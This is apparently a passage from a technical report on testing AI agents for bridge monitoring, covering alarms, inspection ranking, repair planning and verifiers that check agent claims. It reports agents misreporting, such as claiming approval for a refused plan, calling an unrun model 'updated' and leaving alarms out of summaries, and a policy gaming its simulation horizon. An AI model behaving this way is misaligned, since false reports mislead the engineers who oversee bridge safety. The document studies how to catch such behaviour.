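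A follow-up test helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Say a cold night caused most of the false alarms, and the follow-up test uses another vibration sensor on the same bridge. It might confirm 80% of the false alarms along with 95% of the real ones. That would leave 96 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real would rise only from 1 in 127 to about 1 in 107. The agent could describe this as "confirmed by two sensors", which would make the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

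Correlated tests can give false reassurance too. At Dresden, the visual inspections and the crack measurements both relied on the mistaken assumption that failing wires would cause visible cracks, so each additional check added little. An owner should choose a follow-up test that depends on different physics, such as a visit to look for a moved bearing after a vibration alarm.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the agent checks. With hourly checks and the same 1% rate, 1,000 bridges would produce about 87,600 false alarms a year. Many of these would be repeats from the same cold spell, but someone would still have to deal with them. Owners should ask suppliers for the number of alarms per bridge per year, since a percentage per check is a poor guide to the workload.

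### Setting alarm limits

Dam operators have long experience with this problem. The water pressure under a dam rises with the reservoir, so a fixed limit would either go off whenever the reservoir was full or miss a real change when it was low. Engineers therefore often predict each reading with a formula of this kind:

expected reading = constant + effect of water level + effect of season + slow change over time

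They compare the actual reading with the prediction. The slow-change term needs care, because a model that keeps updating it can treat a gradual leak as normal change.

Operators commonly set more than one limit. When a reading is outside its usual range, staff repeat the measurement, check the instrument and look at the dam. A higher limit, based on the pressure at which calculations show the dam would lose too much of its safety margin, can trigger the emergency plan. American emergency plans typically distinguish between an unusual event that does not threaten the dam, a potential failure and an imminent failure, and they specify whom to call in each case. An agent connected only to a flow meter would miss some warning signs. For example, muddy water seeping from an earth dam can mean that the dam is eroding from inside, even if the flow is within its limit.

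This approach lets people decide on the response before an alarm, when they have time to think. An agent can look up the agreed response and start it, but it should not be able to change the limits.

China is connecting alarms on a much larger scale, through a monitoring network that covered 696 long-span bridges in 2025, according to transport ministry figures in Global Times. The network links systems at individual bridges with provincial and national ones and shares data and alerts instantly. The figures do not include the number of false alarms or the response times, which would be the best measures of how well the network works. If each bridge had just one hourly check with a 1% false alarm rate, the network would share about 167 false alarms a day. A central office could learn to ignore them, or it could use the data to find faults that recur in the same type of sensor.

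### What an agent may do with an alarm

An agent could be very useful in the first few minutes after an alarm. It can retrieve the temperature and traffic data, check whether neighbouring sensors changed, look up any maintenance work done that day and find earlier alarms from the same sensor. An engineer might need an hour to collect all this. The agent can also order a check, such as a repeat measurement or a visit by an inspector, because an unnecessary check does little harm compared with a missed failure.

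The agent should not close an alarm on its own. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alarms in the monthly example, but also 5% of the real ones, without an engineer seeing them. This would spare the engineers about 108 alarms a year. But if an engineer needs ten minutes to review each alarm with the agent's notes, all 121 take only about 20 hours a year. That is a small amount of work for 1,000 bridges, so there is little reason to risk missing a real alarm.

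With 87,600 alarms, the same reviews would take 14,600 hours, so the owner would need a better detector or better limits. Engineers should make that change once, test it on past data with planted damage, and record it. Letting the agent dismiss alarms one at a time would reduce the workload similarly, but nobody would have tested the rule it applied.

An agent can also hide an alarm without closing it if it leaves the alarm out of a summary. *Bridge monitoring data analysis and automated report generation* (2026) presents an agent that automates the monitoring reports engineers now prepare by hand. Before relying on such a report, an owner should plant a few alarms in a month of ordinary data and check that the report includes them all. Ordinary code can add the full list of alarms, failed sensors and replaced readings to every report, so that the language model cannot omit them.

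The same restriction should apply to anything that would effectively silence an alarm, including raising a limit, switching off a sensor or overwriting the original readings. The agent can recommend any of these and give its reasons, but an engineer should approve the change, and the alarm stays open until then.

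## Testing the agent's inspection priorities and repair plans

After engineers confirm damage on several bridges, they have to decide which ones get crews and money first. An agent can rank thousands of bridges and give a reason for each position. A spreadsheet formula can also rank them, costs almost nothing, and gives the same answer every time. The agent is worth buying only if it ranks bridges better than the formula or adds something the formula lacks.

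### Ranking 3,389 bridges in Connecticut

*Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization* (Samsami and Khajehdehi, 2026) reports the most informative test so far, which uses real inspection records from six years of federal inventory data on 3,389 Connecticut bridges. The researchers used four methods to rank the bridges as they stood in 2021, then compared the rankings with inspectors' ratings from 2022 to 2025.

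The calendar method follows current practice, scheduling an inspection every 24 months and flagging bridges in poor condition. The rule-based index is a fixed formula that combines current ratings, recent changes, age, traffic and trucks, and gives the ratings the most weight. The statistical learner is a set of decision trees fitted to what happened to other bridges in the sample. The agent is a language model that receives one bridge's record and passages from inspection standards, then writes a priority score from 0 to 100, an inspection interval and a short rationale.

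Samsami and Khajehdehi used three separate definitions of deterioration: any component losing at least one rating point and not recovering by 2025, the deck losing at least one point and not recovering by then, and a bridge going from fair or good condition to poor. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen bridge that deteriorated had a higher priority than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows their results for each method's 300 highest-priority bridges, converted to numbers of bridges.

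| Method | Any component declined | Deck declined | Became poor | Top 300 that became poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 7 |
| Rule-based index | 0.476 | 0.472 | 0.709 | 12 |
| Statistical learner | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 7 |
| Agent | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.705 | 5 |

For the two broader definitions, the agent and the index did no better than guessing. Among the agent's top 300 bridges, 42 had a component that declined, whereas a random 300 would include about 74. The agent prioritized bridges in bad condition, but these were hardly more likely to lose another point than bridges in good condition. Variation between inspectors probably accounts for many of the one-point changes. Repairs may also have distorted the result, because if the agent rightly ranked a bridge at the top and the state then repaired it, the ranking was scored as a mistake.

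The agent and the index both did much better at predicting which bridges would become poor, partly because this task is easier. A bridge whose lowest rating is 5 becomes poor after losing one point, while one whose lowest rating is 8 has to lose four, so any method that puts low ratings first should do fairly well. An owner should therefore also compare the agent with an even simpler rule, such as "inspect the bridges whose lowest rating is 5 first".

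The last column is closer to the decision an agency makes, because an agency can give extra attention to only some of its bridges. The agent's top 300 included five of the roughly 74 bridges that became poor, fewer than the seven expected from random selection. The index's top 300 included 12. These numbers are small, and if none of these bridges were on both lists, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 about one time in seven.

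The agent's count may also be low because the ranking appears to have included bridges that were already poor in 2021. Those bridges could not become poor later, so an agent that sensibly put them at the top would have used many of its 300 places on bridges that could not add to its count. A tester should rank the poor bridges separately.

The results for the statistical learner are harder to trust. Its inputs included the current ratings, so its score of 0.521 for "became poor" probably reflects poor fitting more than a limit of statistical methods. The paper's conclusion also gives the learner scores of 0.68 and 0.83, which contradict the results table. If 0.83 were the correct score for "became poor", the learner would have clearly beaten the agent. Owners may also have other models to compare. For example, the Connecticut Department of Transportation funded its own machine-learning project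 to predict ratings from past inspections.

### Good reasons and good forecasts

A licensed bridge engineer with inspection experience reviewed 100 of the agent's rationales without knowing what later happened to the bridges. The engineer rated 79 of them excellent, 19 good and two weak, for an average of 2.77 out of 3.

This result is compatible with the weak forecasts because the reviewer judged whether each rationale identified the most important factor and fitted the score and interval, not whether the forecast was accurate. For example, the agent gave a score of 72 to an 87-year-old bridge with a deck rated 4, and 42 to a 56-year-old bridge with a deck rated 7. An engineer could reasonably endorse both scores, but only the second bridge's deck declined. The statistical learner gave no reasons, but it was better at predicting which decks would decline.

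Better forecasts reduce wasted inspections, and written reasons let a supervisor notice when the agent didn't know about something relevant, such as a repair made last year. Inspection priority also depends on how many people a failure would affect, so a busy bridge may deserve inspection before a quiet one that is slightly more likely to deteriorate. Testing the agent's priorities only against later condition ratings doesn't measure whether it accounted for the number of people affected.

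Despite the high average, the reviewer also found that the agent repeatedly gave too little weight to scour, in which flowing water washes away the soil around a bridge's foundations. Scour can bring down a bridge suddenly, yet the agent recommended inspection intervals that the reviewer considered too long for vulnerable bridges. It also recommended inconsistent intervals for similar bridges. An owner could reduce this risk with ordinary code that enforces a maximum interval for any bridge with a bad scour rating.

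The agent's scores correlated at 0.85 with the index (1 would be perfect agreement), although the model never received the formula. This is reassuring about the agent's general approach, but it also means an agency could get nearly the same ranking from a spreadsheet, which could also print a basic reason such as "deck rated 4, built in 1934". To improve on the spreadsheet, the agent would need information that the formula cannot use, such as an inspector's written comments, but the Connecticut agent received only the coded inventory fields.

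### Scheduling repairs in a simulation

An inspection ranking does not determine which repairs to buy or when. *LLM agents for explainable bridge portfolio maintenance scheduling under uncertainty* (Mariniello, Pastore and Asprone, 2026) tests an agent on this problem in a simulation where bridges deteriorate and the budget rises and falls. At each decision, the agent receives the state of the bridge network, the actions it may take and the operating rules. It returns an explanation and a plan that the simulation can carry out.

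The simulations covered networks of 6 to 100 bridges over periods of 7 to 60 years. The researchers gave the agent five different attitudes to risk. The best version had no structural failures and finished with up to 30% more money than the most cautious versions. Aggressive versions had occasional failures. An owner should therefore treat the instruction about risk as a policy decision, and test the agent with the exact instruction it will use.

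In small networks and over long periods, the agent did about as well as the other strategies, which included fixed rules and methods that adapt as conditions change. It did better than they did in large networks with little time to act, where the other strategies had failure rates of 20% to 60%.

How good this result is depends on whether the percentages are shares of bridges or of simulated runs. A 20% failure rate would be very poor if it meant that 20 of 100 bridges failed. But if it meant that 20% of runs included at least one failure among 100 bridges, each bridge would need only a 0.22% chance of failing, because 1 − 0.9978¹⁰⁰ is about 0.2. With the same chance per bridge, only 1.3% of runs with six bridges would include a failure, so large networks look worse on this measure even when each bridge is equally safe. Before using the result, an owner should check which meaning applies,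 what condition counts as a failure, and whether the budget was large enough for any strategy to succeed.

A repair-planning agent also needs to be compared with the best conventional planner available. One candidate is the maintenance policy that Kameshwar and Du developed for FHWA, which works within a network's limits on money and other resources. In structural design, *Vibe Building* (2026) made a similar comparison between a language-model system and a plain search program that used no language model. Each produced acceptable designs in 58 of 59 cases. The language-model system was faster, using about 56% of the permitted calculations while the search used nearly all of them, but its designs needed 5.66% more concrete.

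Simulation is good for comparing strategies under identical conditions, including budget cuts and runs of bad luck that an owner would never impose on real bridges. If a planner neglects a failing bridge in a simulation, that is a good reason not to use the planner.

Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because it depends on the simulated rates of deterioration. Suppose a simulation gives a bridge a 10% chance of losing a rating point each year, so that it takes 30 years on average to fall from 7 to 4. If the true chance is 15%, the fall takes 20 years on average, and a plan that looked safe may schedule the repair ten years too late. A simulation also includes only the dangers its developers thought of. The wires in the Carola Bridge broke without any matching change in its visible condition, so a planner trained on simulated condition ratings would have had no signal to act on.

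### Checking every possible future

Running a simulation 1,000 times can miss a rare sequence of events that leads to a collapse. Probabilistic model checking avoids this by calculating the exact chance of failure over every sequence the model allows. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to a maintenance policy for three hypothetical bridges.

A state in this model consists of the three condition ratings, the money left, and the current year. Every year, the policy chooses an action for each bridge: nothing (0 units), minor maintenance (1 unit), major maintenance (2 units) or replacement (4 units). The budget is 10 units every four years, and unspent money does not carry over. If the policy does nothing for a bridge, its rating either stays the same or falls by one point, and ratings fall faster for bridges in worse condition. The model has 156,579 states over 20 years.

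The chance of failure from any state follows from the states that can come next:

chance of failure = sum of (chance of moving to each next state × chance of failure from there)

The chance of failure is 1 once a bridge has failed and 0 if all three bridges are still standing at the end. Suppose a bridge is rated 2 with two years left, and the policy does nothing. If the bridge has a 30% chance of dropping to a rating of 1 in the first year and then a 40% chance of failing in the second, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the policy instead always replaces a bridge rated 1, and replacement always works, the chance is zero.

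Gross trained the policy, a neural network rather than a language model, by trial and error. The checker found a 3.55% chance that at least one bridge would fail within 20 years. For the model, this proves that the chance of failure is at most 5% and disproves that it is at most 1%. A better policy could have avoided failure entirely. The budget was not the problem, because the trained policy had only about a one-in-a-million chance of using it up.

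The checks also showed that the policy had learned to save money near the end of the simulation, because bridge failures after year 20 did not count. When Gross changed the policy's input so that it always showed one of the last four years, the chance of failure rose to 7.5%. A language-model planner could do the same if its instructions mention a final year, so testers should check the bridges' condition at the end of a simulation as well as the money left over. The policy also focused more on the first bridge than on the others, even when the third was in the worst condition.

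These proofs apply only to the model. Gross invented some of the deterioration rates and assumed that every condition rating was correct. The method also becomes impractical for large networks. If each bridge has ten possible ratings, three bridges have 1,000 combinations, six have a million, and 100 have 10¹⁰⁰. Checking only the states that a policy can reach makes the problem smaller (27,856 states in this case), but probably not small enough for a statewide network.

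### Letting a language model choose among checked plans

Language-model planners are harder to check. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) managed it for small language models playing simple games. Their program described each state to the model in words, turned the model's answer into an action, and built the set of reachable states for the checker.

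This required fixing the random settings so that the same text always produced the same answer. The model could not remember earlier steps, and it had to choose from a short list of actions. Even then, one model took more than four hours on a game with 17 reachable states. A free-form maintenance planner breaks all three conditions. It may give different answers to the same text, its answer may depend on an earlier conversation, and it can suggest an action that nobody included in the model, such as improving the drainage first.

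The results also show why the property being checked must include completing the task. In one game, the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into the water. Four of the five language models fell in at least 96% of the time, compared with 18% for a conventionally trained policy. The fifth never fell in, but it reached only four squares, too few to get across. Similarly, a maintenance planner could avoid every collapse by closing every bridge, so an owner also needs to check how many bridges stay open. The language models in this test were very small. Current ones should play much better, but they would be just as hard to check.

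An owner can avoid much of this by limiting what the language model decides. Engineers prepare a few maintenance plans, and a model checker confirms that each meets the safety requirement. The language model interprets the engineer's request, picks a plan and explains the choice, and ordinary code rejects any plan not on the list. The owner then needs to trust the language model much less, because even a bad choice is a plan that passed the check.

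Switching between plans can break this guarantee. Suppose plan A repairs bridge 1 in odd years and bridge 2 in even years, and plan B does the opposite. Either plan maintains both bridges, but if the language model follows plan B in odd years and plan A in even years, it never repairs bridge 1. The owner should either make the agent keep to one plan or have the checker calculate the worst result of any sequence of choices. If that result is acceptable, the language model can choose freely among the permitted actions.

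### Errors in the records behind the plan

Forecasting deterioration requires records of past ratings and repairs, which many agencies have only in old reports. *LLM-Powered Report-Driven Markov Modelling for Large-Scale Predictive Bridge Maintenance in Japan* describes a system that reads inspection cards and PDFs for 800 bridges with about 10,000 components. A language model extracts data on ratings, damage, repairs and traffic. A statistical model then estimates how quickly each component deteriorates and when to repair it to minimize its lifetime cost.

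The developers report near-human accuracy in reading the documents and an 18% lower expected cost than with fixed schedules or simple rankings. They also report a 23% drop in the expected risk of severe deterioration. The savings are forecasts from the same model that chose the repair dates, so they do not show that any real bridge cost less to maintain.

Small reading errors can noticeably change such a forecast. Suppose 10% of components lose a rating point between two inspections, and the language model misreads 5% of all ratings by one point, equally often up and down. About 10% of the pairs of ratings then contain an error, and half of those pairs will show a drop. The apparent rate of decline is roughly 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%. The planner would overestimate the rate of deterioration by 40% and repair many bridges too early. More data would not correct the estimate, because the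 errors consistently bias it upward.

An error rate of 5% is plausible for difficult documents. *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data from Diverse Historical Tables?* (2025) found errors in 4.6% of the cells that Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted from old county tables. Half of the wrong numbers were within 5.5% of the correct value, so a check for impossible values would miss them.

The specialised vocabulary of bridge reports can cause more errors. In *Improved Information Extraction from Bridge Inspection Reports using Fine-tuned Generative Pre-trained Transformers*, Omar and Moselhi used GPT-3.5 to turn comments by inspectors in Québec into standard severity levels. Its accuracy for spalling was 61.63%, even though the rule was to record "significant" wherever a comment mentioned spalling. After further training on 285 examples, it reached 98.64%. Without the extra training,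 a newer model would probably do better than GPT-3.5 did, but the result shows how much an agency can gain from a few hundred carefully labelled records. The trained model still got between 0.9% and 1.4% of records wrong for each of five types of defect, so up to 6% of records could contain at least one error.

Long documents and unclear positions add to the difficulty. Varghese and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash made frequent errors as it was given more text from Vermont's inspection reports, and they had to process some reports again with a stronger model. *A basic study toward developing a benchmark for language models* (Takeda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model's internal data for a bridge with four girders and could not recover which parts were to the left or right of others unless the text stated it. The researchers caution that this does not directly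 test understanding, but the result is still a good reason to record a part as "girder 3" instead of "the girder to the left of the damaged one".

Asking a language model to check the finished database is not enough. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025) describes a health research project in which researchers planted errors in a table and asked a model to compare it with the original documents. The model caught one of ten wrong dates. It missed all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. For a bridge database, a person should compare a random sample of entries with the original reports, plus every entry that shows a large change or a rating of 4 or below.

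### Replaying past years

An owner can run a test like the Connecticut one on its own bridges. The agent receives only the records that existed on a past date, such as January 2019, and ranks the bridges or plans the repairs. The tester then compares its choices with what happened afterward. The test should be repeated from several starting dates so that one harsh winter or a change of inspectors does not determine the result.

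When an agent is tested on old inspection reports, it must not have access to later information. A language model trained in 2026 may have learned from news reports or the public federal inventory that a certain bridge closed in 2021. Removing names, structure numbers and exact locations makes the model less likely to use that knowledge. The test data must also exclude any later corrections to the reports.

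The rule-based index should receive the same records as the agent, and the owner should fix its weights before looking at the results. Each method's list should then contain as many bridges as the agency could visit or repair. If crews can make 300 extra visits, the number of important problems in each top 300 matters more than the order of the other 3,000 bridges. A small agency may need to pool its records with those of other agencies, because at Connecticut's rate only about seven of 300 bridges would become poor in four years, too few to tell whether a method did well by chance.

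Repairs make the comparison harder. If the owner left alone a bridge that the agent would have repaired, the records show how the bridge fared without the repair. But if the owner repaired a bridge that the agent would have left alone, the records can't show how it would have fared without the repair. The tester should count these cases separately and ask independent engineers to judge them from the old records, without telling the engineers which plan came from the agent.

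The tester should also run each case several times. If only 240 of the agent's top 300 bridges appear in every run, some of the other 60 places depend on chance, whereas the index gives the same list each time. The tester should then change details that should not matter, such as the order of the fields, the format of the dates or which bridge comes first in the list. These changes should not move more bridges in or out of the top 300 than repeating an identical run does.

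Finally, the tester changes a detail that should affect the bridge's priority. Lowering the deck rating from 6 to 4 should raise the priority, and so should a worse scour rating. If the agent names scour as the main concern but the score stays the same when the scour rating changes from safe to critical, the agent's explanation does not describe what determined the score.

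## Checking a single recommendation before anyone acts on it

An agent that does well on past years' data can still be wrong about the bridge an engineer is working on today. Someone has to check the agent's recommendation for that bridge before anyone spends money or closes a lane. Checking a recommendation usually takes less work than producing it, and ordinary code can do much of the checking.

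Suppose an agent reports that rust has cut the capacity of a steel beam on the North Hanley Road bridge by 10%. It concludes that the lowest load rating factor has dropped from 0.43 to 0.39 and that the owner should lower the weight limits. It cites the March 2016 inspection report. The first and simplest check is whether the agent has the right bridge, because even a careful calculation is useless if it concerns the wrong one.

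| Check | How to do it here |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the structure exist? | Look up 15558X in the inventory and compare the road name |
| 2. Does the cited record exist? | Find the 2016 report and search it for the passage the agent quotes |
| 3. Does the record concern this component? | Confirm that the passage describes this beam in this span, and look for a later report |
| 4. Does the number follow from the inputs? | Recalculate the load rating factor |
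| 5. Is it physically plausible? | Compare the loss of steel with the beam's thickness and with earlier measurements |
| 6. Does the action follow from the finding? | Ask whether a lower weight limit deals with lost strength |

The calculation in this recommendation is wrong. The agent took 10% off the factor, but the loss applies to the beam's whole capacity, including the part that carries the bridge's own weight. With the proportions in the earlier load rating example, the factor would fall by a quarter, to 0.32. The agent is right to recommend lower limits, but it would set them too high. Reviewers can easily accept this kind of mistake when the recommendation links to a genuine report.

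Each check has its own weak points. A mistyped bridge number may belong to another real bridge, so the road name should be checked too. Code can confirm that a quotation is in the report, but the next sentence of the report may say that a crew repaired the beam. A plausibility rule can reject real damage because it looks surprising, so findings that fail this check should go to an engineer and never be deleted. The last check catches repairs that sound sensible but don't fix the problem. For example, painting a rusty beam slows further rust but does not restore the lost steel.

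### Planting faults in a synthetic town

Shinohara (2026), in *Auditable Closed-Loop AI Agents for Urban Bridge Digital Twins*, tested an automated version of the first three checks in SynthTown, a simulated municipality with 50 bridges and 842 components whose true condition is known. The agent must write its answers as separate claims in a fixed format, each with a subject, a value and citations. A verifier, which is a fixed program rather than a language model, then checks that the subject exists, each citation leads to a stored record, and the record concerns the subject.

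The agent had 18 tasks. Ten were requests for the condition grade of a component, one was for a risk ranking and one was for an annual plan. Three were attempts to get the agent to approve a plan, which it had no authority to do, and three were questions about bridges that did not exist. The right response to those last six was to abstain.

A script planted faults in the agent's answers with a probability of 0.30. It left out a citation, swapped one component's number for another's, invented a bridge, or claimed approval for a plan that the software had refused. The table converts Shinohara's percentages to numbers of tasks. An abstention counts as correct if the task called for one.

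| Setup | Correct | Unsafe | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, no verifier | 10 (55.6%) | 5 (27.8%) | 3 (16.7%) |
| Planted faults, verifier | 12 (66.7%) | 0 | 8 (44.4%) |
| Planted faults, verifier and repair | 13 (72.2%) | 0 | 6 (33.3%) |
| No planted faults, verifier and repair | 17 (94.4%) | 0 | 6 (33.3%) |

The verifier removed all five unsafe answers, and the agent abstained on five more tasks. Some of those abstentions discarded useful work, so Shinohara added a repair step. When a claim about a component's grade has missing or wrong evidence, the repair program looks up the component's stored condition and rewrites the claim with the right citation. It deletes claims it cannot repair, and if no claims are left, the agent abstains.

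By the rule for zero misses, finding no unsafe answers in 18 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. There is less evidence about the verifier itself, because only five answers were unsafe to begin with. Catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. But a fixed program that rejects one bridge missing from the database will reject every such bridge. The main uncertainty is how it would handle faults unlike the four in the script, such as false entries in the database or hidden instructions in a document. Because the faults were scripted, the 27.8% does not measure how often a language model would make such mistakes.

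The three checks, as Shinohara lists them, do not compare the claimed value with the value in the record. They would therefore miss a likely fault, in which an agent cites the right inspection of the right deck but reports the wrong grade. An owner's verifier should also compare the two values, which is easy when both are numbers.

Deciding whether a record concerns the subject of a claim is also difficult. Shinohara's first version required the record and the claim to have the same identifier, so it rejected valid claims about a bridge that rested on evidence about one of its girders. The revised version accepts evidence about a component for a claim about the whole bridge. This is necessary, but it could let a record that one bearing is sound support a claim that the bridge is sound. For claims about a whole bridge's condition, the code should require records for every main component.

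The most useful finding is that the agent could state that a plan had approval, even though it had no tool for approving one and the software refused and logged the attempt. A manager who read that statement could order the work, so blocking the action isn't enough. The verifier should accept the word "approved" only if the database holds a decision by a named person. Similarly, it should accept "inspected", "repaired" or "tested" only if there is a record of the inspection, repair or test.

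### From a decision back to the inspector's words

In SynthTown, a reviewer can trace a decision back through five linked records: the chosen plan, the plan's calculated cost and risk, the forecasts behind that calculation, an inspection observation behind the forecasts, and the exact words in the inspection report. The database stores the quotation and its position in the report, and code compares the quotation with the text at that position. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to search a long report for the sentence cited to support a repair.

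Two other rules make the trace more useful. No observation can enter the database without its document, position and wording. Each observation also carries two dates, the year it describes and the year it entered the database, so a reviewer can see what was known when someone made the decision. (Parts of the system have since run on real bridge records from the Japanese city of Utsunomiya.)

Shinohara's test traced one observation to its source, out of the 4,365 in the database when the plan was made. That one intact chain shows that the links work. To check a real plan, a reviewer should trace several observations chosen at random, plus those that would change the decision if they were wrong. Observations will also be harder to extract from real reports than from SynthTown's, which came from templates that the extraction program was already set up to handle.

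A claim traced correctly to its source can still be false if the source is wrong. At Memphis, a perfect trace would have led to the ultrasonic test of 1982, which was mistaken.

### Working through a reliability index of 2.91

In one dialogue with SHM-Agents, the monitoring agent from Harbin, the user asks for the reliability of a cable-stayed bridge and gets an index of 2.91 and a failure probability of 0.18%. The two figures agree:

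failure probability = Φ(−index) = Φ(−2.91) ≈ 0.0018

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, found in any statistics program. Agreement shows only that the conversion is right. The owner has to compare 2.91 with a target to decide whether it is good enough.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, recommends targets that depend on the kind of failure. An ultimate limit state is a failure of strength or stability, such as a collapse. A serviceability limit state means that the structure no longer works as it should, for example because it sags too much, but nobody is in danger. JCSS's *Target Reliability* has these values for a period of one year:

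| Kind of failure | Target index | Failure probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate, all structures | 3.1 to 4.7 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ultimate, large consequences (includes main bridges) | 3.7 to 4.7 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Serviceability, irreversible | 1.3 to 2.3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

A reliability index of 2.91 misses every target for ultimate failure but meets every target for serviceability. If the agent calculated the chance of collapse within a year, the result is an alarming 18 times the most lenient target probability for a main bridge. If it calculated the chance of permanent sagging, the bridge is comfortably within the target. The dialogue does not specify the limit state, so nobody can tell which probability the agent calculated.

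It does not give the time period either. If 0.18% is the chance of failure in one year and that chance is the same every year, the chance over 50 years is 8.6%. If 0.18% already covers 50 years, the chance per year is about 0.0036%, or an index of about 4.0, which would meet the lowest target for a main bridge but miss the higher ones. The Eurocode, Europe's design standard, therefore sets separate targets for each period. For an ordinary structure, a target of 4.7 for one year represents the same level of safety as 3.8 for 50 years.

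Even with both facts, the owner would need an engineer to choose the target. JCSS usually recommends lower targets for existing structures than for new ones, because strengthening a finished bridge costs much more than adding steel to a design. A verifier can't choose the target, but it can reject any reliability index stated without a limit state, a period and a target.

The agent's summary also wrongly describes the finite element model as "updated", although Bao and colleagues had not yet implemented updating. An engineer who believed the summary would take 2.91 to describe the bridge's current condition, including any change since construction. A second program given the same model would also get 2.91 and appear to confirm it.

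Checking for the cited record would catch this error. The word "updated" first appears in the agent's plan, then in the command to the reliability program and in the summary, but not in the program's result. A verifier that required a record of the update, with a date and the measured frequencies, would find none and remove the claim. Comparing the summary with the log of programs that ran would also catch the error, because the log would contain a reliability calculation but no updating step.

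In real use, a verifier should also check each input named in the request against the file the program opened. In the paper's dialogue, the user asks for a calculation based on a file of uncertainties, such as the variation in material strength, but only accelerometer data is listed as input. This could be a mistake in the paper.

Another dialogue gives the bridge's first natural frequency as 0.048, without a unit. If that means cycles per second, a full swing would take 21 seconds, unusually slow for a cable-stayed bridge. If it is a fraction of the sampling rate of 50 readings per second, the frequency is 2.4 cycles per second, which would be fast for a long span. A plausibility check should reject the number until someone supplies the unit.

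In another, the user asks what the bridge's cables are made of, and the agent replies that they are "usually" high-strength steel strands with a cross-section of 140 square millimetres and a strength of 1,860 megapascals. Multiplying the two gives about 260 kilonewtons per strand, which is reasonable. But "usually" is an odd word in an answer about one bridge, and because the agent cites no document, a reader can't tell whether the numbers come from the bridge's own files or from general knowledge of such cables.

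### Recalculating independently

A second engineer or program should repeat the calculation of any important number. The second calculation is independent if it starts from the original documents, uses a different method where possible, and finishes before anyone compares the answers.

It matters most that the checker starts from the documents rather than from the agent's list of inputs. In the tunnel test by Duangsano and colleagues, the agent missed the surface load. A second program given the agent's list would have repeated the error, while an engineer working from the specification would probably have included the load.

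The second method can be very simple. A beam resting on two supports under an even load has a greatest bending moment of:

moment = load per metre × span² ÷ 8

For a load of 30 kilonewtons per metre on a 20-metre span, the rough formula gives a bending moment of 1,500 kilonewton-metres. If the agent's finite element model gives 15,000, someone has probably confused units or misplaced a decimal point. The formula takes a minute to apply and doesn't rely on any of the agent's software. It is too rough to settle a disagreement of 5%, so the reviewer should decide beforehand how large a difference needs explaining.

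A second copy of the same language model is a much weaker check than an independent one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calculations and gets 50 wrong. If an independent check is also wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong in only two or three cases, and rarely by the same amount. Nearly all 50 errors will show up as disagreements, along with about 48 correct answers for which the check made an error. But suppose a copy of the model repeats 40 of the 50 errors because it misreads the same phrases in the same way. Only the other ten will show up as disagreements, and the 40 repeated errors will look confirmed. The copy still has some value as an extra check because it catches errors that vary from one run to the next.

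Ordinary code also needs testing on a case with a known answer. While developing SynthTown, Shinohara built a detector meant to compare a statistic from the sensor data with the same statistic from shuffled data. The two calculations mistakenly used different statistics, and the detector raised 31 false alarms. Tests of the individual functions had not revealed the mistake, which was found because the true number of anomalies was known.

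Recalculation also guards against mistakes that the reliability index does not count. The JCSS targets exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance, which are left to quality assurance and supervision. An index of 4.4 corresponds to about five failures in a million per year. If one calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that nobody notices, such mistakes are 200 times as common as the failures the index describes. Most would not bring down a bridge, but how far engineers can trust even a very high index still depends on how well the calculation was checked.

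### Verification in a working maintenance product

IBM researchers have put a similar design into maintenance software that companies already use. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Condition Insight Agent, which assesses equipment such as motors. The researchers evaluated it on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites.

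Ordinary code first turns work orders, meter readings and known types of failure into a structured summary. The language model receives this summary instead of the raw readings, and uses it to write an explanation and recommendations and to put the asset in a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate program independently assigns a category by applying fixed rules to the same evidence. When the two categories differ, the developers look for an error in the model's reasoning and adjust its instructions. The recommendations are only advisory, and the system starts no work itself.

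The model's category matched the fixed rules about 70% of the time when it was given a general request for a summary, and about 89% of the time when its instructions included the rules. At 89%, the model would still disagree with the rules on about 165 of 1,500 assets. Since the rules already give a category, an owner could use that and have the model write only the explanation. Agreement with the rules doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct, because the rules can be wrong about a particular machine. Maintenance staff overrode some results, mainly because they had local knowledge or knew of planned changes that were missing from the system.

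The explanations are harder to verify than the categories. O'Donncha and colleagues used other language models to judge whether the evidence supported each statement, and report that fewer than 1% were unsupported. That figure is probably too low. The judges scored each statement from 1 to 3, and only a 1 counted as unsupported, so partly supported statements passed. The judges also worked from the structured summary, so they could not detect work orders that the code had summarised wrongly. Changing the judge changed the scores, but not the direction of the differences between versions.

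The "Not Enough Data" category may be the best feature for a bridge owner to copy. A substantial share of the assets fell into it, so staff know where to collect evidence. The system takes 15 to 30 seconds per asset, while practitioners estimate that gathering the same information by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. Staff could use some of the time saved to check the assets with too little data.

### How often models guess

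A category for missing evidence helps only if the model uses it. Language models differ greatly in how readily they admit that they do not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions on subjects from law to engineering. The first version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The measure it calls the hallucination rate is:

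guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

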